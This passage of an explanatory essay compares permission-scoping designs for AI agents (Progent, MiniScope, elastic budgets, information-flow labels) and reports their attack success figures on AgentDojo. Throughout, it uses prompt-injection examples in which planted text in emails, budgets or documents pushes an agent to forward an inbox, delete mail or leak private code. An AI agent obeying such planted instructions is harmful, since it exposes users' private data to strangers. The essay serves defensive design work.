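The classifier removed 21 of the 25 permissions (84%). One of the 21 was necessary, so the number of unneeded permissions fell from 22 to 2. This is a large improvement, but the count doesn't measure how much harm the remaining two could do. The calendar permission is fairly harmless here, but with the email permission, an instruction planted in the budget could make the agent send the file to a stranger.

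Without this permission, the agent can't finish the task. It can ask Ana for the permission, give up, or look for the expense figures elsewhere. The company should therefore give the agent a simple way to ask, and keep other credentials, like the old API token that Ben's assistant found, out of its reach.

### Rules on each tool call

A permission to send email usually covers every recipient and every message. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports that the agent frameworks it audited limited which tools an agent could see, but didn't by default check whether each call was allowed. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes this check using the tool's name and the details of the call, so a rule can allow a message to Leo and block the same message to anyone else.

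Progent works as follows:

1. A model reads the user's request and writes a list of rules for the task.
2. A program outside the agent compares every tool call with the rules. It blocks any call that matches a "forbid" rule or that no "allow" rule covers.
3. After a call, the model decides whether the result could require different rules. It makes this decision without seeing the result. If the answer is yes, it reads the result and proposes a new list.
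4. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the new list would allow any call that the old one blocked.
5. If it would not, Progent adopts the new list automatically. If it would, the change needs approval.

Progent adopts a new policy without approval only if the current policy already allows every call that the new one allows.

Suppose Ana asks her agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from a colleague. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list calls for a summary of her recent mail to be sent to her on Slack, so the agent needs permission to read the mail and post the message, and Progent requests approval. Once the agent finds Ana's Slack name, Progent can narrow the rule to messages addressed to her without further approval. If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward her inbox to a stranger, no rule allows it.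 Even if that instruction causes the model to propose such a rule, the solver detects that the rule would expand the agent's permissions.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks with instructions planted in the data. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second test, ASB, from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before.

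In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. The solver's check therefore blocked nothing, and the 1.0% result is mainly due to the model that wrote the rules. The attack success rate was 2.5% when the first policy stayed fixed throughout each task, and zero when a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and each expansion.

Progent can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls. Shi and colleagues left out of their tests two AgentDojo attacks that persuaded a travel agent to book a different legitimate hotel, since a rule that allows hotel bookings would allow those bookings too.

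### The smallest set of scopes that covers a plan

Progent depends on a model to write good rules. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates the permissions from the agent's plan, using the OAuth scopes that services already offer.

MiniScope first reads each service's public documentation to learn which operations each scope allows. Scope names can be misleading. In Google Calendar, a scope for reading only public events allows more kinds of operation than one whose name suggests reading all events. Many operations are available through several scopes, including 24 of the 37 in Google Calendar, so choosing the narrowest scope for each operation separately may not give the best combination.

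When the agent submits a plan, MiniScope solves an integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which each scope is either chosen or not:

minimise Σ cost(v) × x(v)

Here x(v) is 1 if MiniScope chooses scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(v) is the number of operations that v allows. Together, the chosen scopes must cover every operation in the plan. For example, suppose a plan needs to list Ana's calendars and read an event. One scope allows 2 operations, including listing calendars, and another allows 5, including reading an event. A third allows 12, including both. The counts for the two narrow scopes add up to 2 + 5 = 7, so MiniScope chooses them over the broad one.

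MiniScope prompts the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't already have. The user can refuse, or allow it once, for the session or always. MiniScope then checks each call and adds the user's real credentials outside the agent, much as Docker's proxy does. If an email tells the agent to delete messages after replying, the new plan needs a broader scope, and MiniScope prompts the user to approve it. If the user had already granted that scope, MiniScope would let the deletion through.

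Zhu and colleagues compared MiniScope's calculation with models that received the same plans and scope lists. On invented requests for ten real applications, the commercial models chose the smallest set of scopes 70% to 83% of the time, and the open models 20% to 34%. MiniScope was bound to score perfectly because its own formula defined the smallest set. The speed comparison is more persuasive. On tasks that spanned several applications, an agent took 4.91 seconds without scoping, 5.23 seconds with MiniScope and 20.50 seconds when a model chose the scopes.

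The researchers also applied the formula to connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services. Of the nine connectors checked, six requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that allowed 50 operations, although scopes allowing 32 would have covered all the functions it offered. Its permissions included changing and deleting email, but it advertised only reading.

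There may be more than one smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope uses its cost formula to choose between them and doesn't discuss whether there is only one best answer. Suppose two scopes both allow the operation Ana needs, but one also shows her contacts and the other her location. Neither scope contains the other, and counting operations doesn't show which data is worse to expose. The service or the company is better placed than a formula to decide which data matters more.

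### A price on extra permissions

MiniScope and Progent can both leave an agent with permissions it no longer uses. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes charging the agent by the minute for extra permissions, from a budget that refills over time. The agent always has a small baseline and can request more within limits its owner sets. The extra permissions expire automatically, and the agent loses all of them if the budget runs out. A ceiling forbids certain combinations of permissions regardless of the budget.

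The price per minute is:

cost = s × Σ (h × w)

The sum covers every permission above the baseline. The power w might be 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent has made other requests recently. The multiplier s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination of untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to change or send things outside. If one of these three is present, s is 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5. If two are present, s is 3, and the system refuses any request that would add the third.

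The proposal gives the example of an agent that repairs a failing build in a public repository. The agent has already read public issues, which count as untrusted text, so the charge for reading the code is 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access would add an outside channel, raising the rate for holding both permissions to 3 × (1 + 3) = 12. The agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, then adds write access for six minutes. A slight surcharge for the second request raises the rate to 14. The total charge is 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units, compared with 240 if the agent had requested both permissions for 20 minutes at the start.

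In a second case, planted text tells an agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent obtains eight private repositories before the price of a ninth exceeds its budget. The owner then receives one request covering 22 repositories instead of 22 separate prompts. The ceiling prevents publication, while the budget only limits how much the agent can read and for how long, which may not help much when a leak takes seconds.

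These figures come from a simulation with values that Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa chose to illustrate the idea. It is also unclear whether agents would try to save money. The test of labelled tools suggests that seeing a cost mostly changes the order in which an agent tries things, so an enforced budget would have to provide much of the restriction. However, an attacker who controls the agent can spend the whole budget and stop legitimate tasks.

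### Limits on where data may go

In GitLost, the agent leaked data by combining its permission to read a private file with its permission to post a public comment. Information-flow control addresses this by labelling data. The labels stay with the data as the agent copies, summarises or combines it, and limit where the results may go.

Suppose Ana's agent reads the payroll file, labelled "finance only", and a supplier's document, labelled "untrusted". A summary of both carries both labels. If the agent tries to email it to the supplier, a program outside the model blocks the message because the supplier isn't in finance. The agent can still send the summary to a colleague in finance. The "untrusted" label can stop the supplier's text from determining who receives a payment.

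Shi and colleagues describe two systems of this kind. CaMeL works out from the user's request which steps the agent will take and how data will pass between them. If Ana asks the agent to summarise the supplier's document and send the result to Leo, planted text might make the summary wrong, but it can't add another recipient. FIDES tracks two kinds of label while the agent runs, one for confidentiality and one for whether the source is trustworthy.

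According to Shi and colleagues, CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design and makes it less useful, though they don't say how many tasks it can no longer complete. For example, an agent that may not add steps based on what it reads can't carry out a to-do list in a colleague's email. Progent could allow this with approval. FIDES requires someone to label the data sources beforehand, and the labels can be too restrictive. The total salary bill may be safe to show an auditor, but if the agent calculates it from payroll data, the total carries the payroll label until someone with authority removes it.

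Parkinson and colleagues use a simpler version that records the kinds of data handled during a session and keeps that record even after the permissions expire. Once an agent has read both untrusted text and private data, it can't publish anything for the rest of the session. This would stop a leak like GitLost without tracking each sentence, but it would also stop an agent from moving private code to a public repository when its owner wanted that. The owner would have to approve an exception or have a trusted process prepare a clean copy.

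### Who should decide

The designs divide the decision differently.

| Design | Who or what sets the permissions | What happens when the agent needs more |
|---|---|---|
| Noyan's three checks | A classifier, within a fixed role ceiling | The task fails or the user receives a request |
| Progent | A model that writes rules | A person or a preset rule approves the expansion |
| MiniScope | A formula applied to the agent's plan | The user approves the scope |
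| Elastic least privilege | The agent, within its owner's limits | The agent pays, or the owner decides if the budget is too low |

Any design that sets permissions before work begins faces the objection that an agent often discovers what it needs along the way. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that the boundaries of a task can be ambiguous, and recommends judging these systems by wrongly refused requests and the burden on users as well as by the attacks they stop. Noyan's 23% figure shows how serious the refusals can be.

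The reply is to start with narrow permissions and make them easy to extend. Progent needed approval for only 6% of its policy updates on AgentDojo, since the rest kept or narrowed the existing permissions. That is encouraging, but AgentDojo's tasks are fairly short, and an agent that works for days may make many more unexpected requests. For such work, it may be reasonable to grant harmless read permissions in advance and require approval only for writing, sending and deleting.

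Another objection is that an attacker may mislead the model that sets the permissions. Several designs reduce this risk by having the model decide before it sees any outside text. ceLLMate does this for browser agents. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, which does the same for coding agents. Before any repository text or tool output is available, the host program turns a prediction into a limit on permissions for the whole task. Agents that help with part of the task can receive only permissions within that limit.

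This protection fails if the user's request contains an attacker's text. Zhu and colleagues give the example of someone who pastes in a customer's message that contains a hidden instruction. A fixed ceiling is then the better safeguard, because no wording can raise it. The overlap rule for delegation tokens has the same effect, since a misled model can't grant a permission that either Ana or the agent lacks.

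The hardest objection is that a design can't safely rely on users to notice a rare bad permission request when they approve so many. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a report by Anthropic that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. The figure doesn't show how many of those approvals were mistakes, as most of the requests may have been reasonable.

MiniScope would still prompt users often. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it interrupted between 18% and 60% of requests to ask for permission, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. These figures don't measure how often users approved. A user who always chose "Always allow" saw only a few prompts before the prompts stopped, but by then the agent had permanently collected every permission it had ever needed, which would have recreated the broad role.

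The best response is to ask the user less often and give them better information. The system can grant requests within a narrow, low-risk limit, refuse those that break a fixed rule, and ask the user about the rest. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa recommend building each approval prompt from facts that the trusted service holds, such as the task and the permissions requested, because planted text may have influenced the agent's explanation.

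A sensible division of work has the company set the maximum permissions, a model propose permissions based on the user's request, and a service outside the agent enforce them. For Ana's comparison of the travel line, that service could add access to the expense records without asking her if the company had classed them as routine for budget work. It should ask her before letting the agent email anyone outside the company, because nothing in her request requires that.
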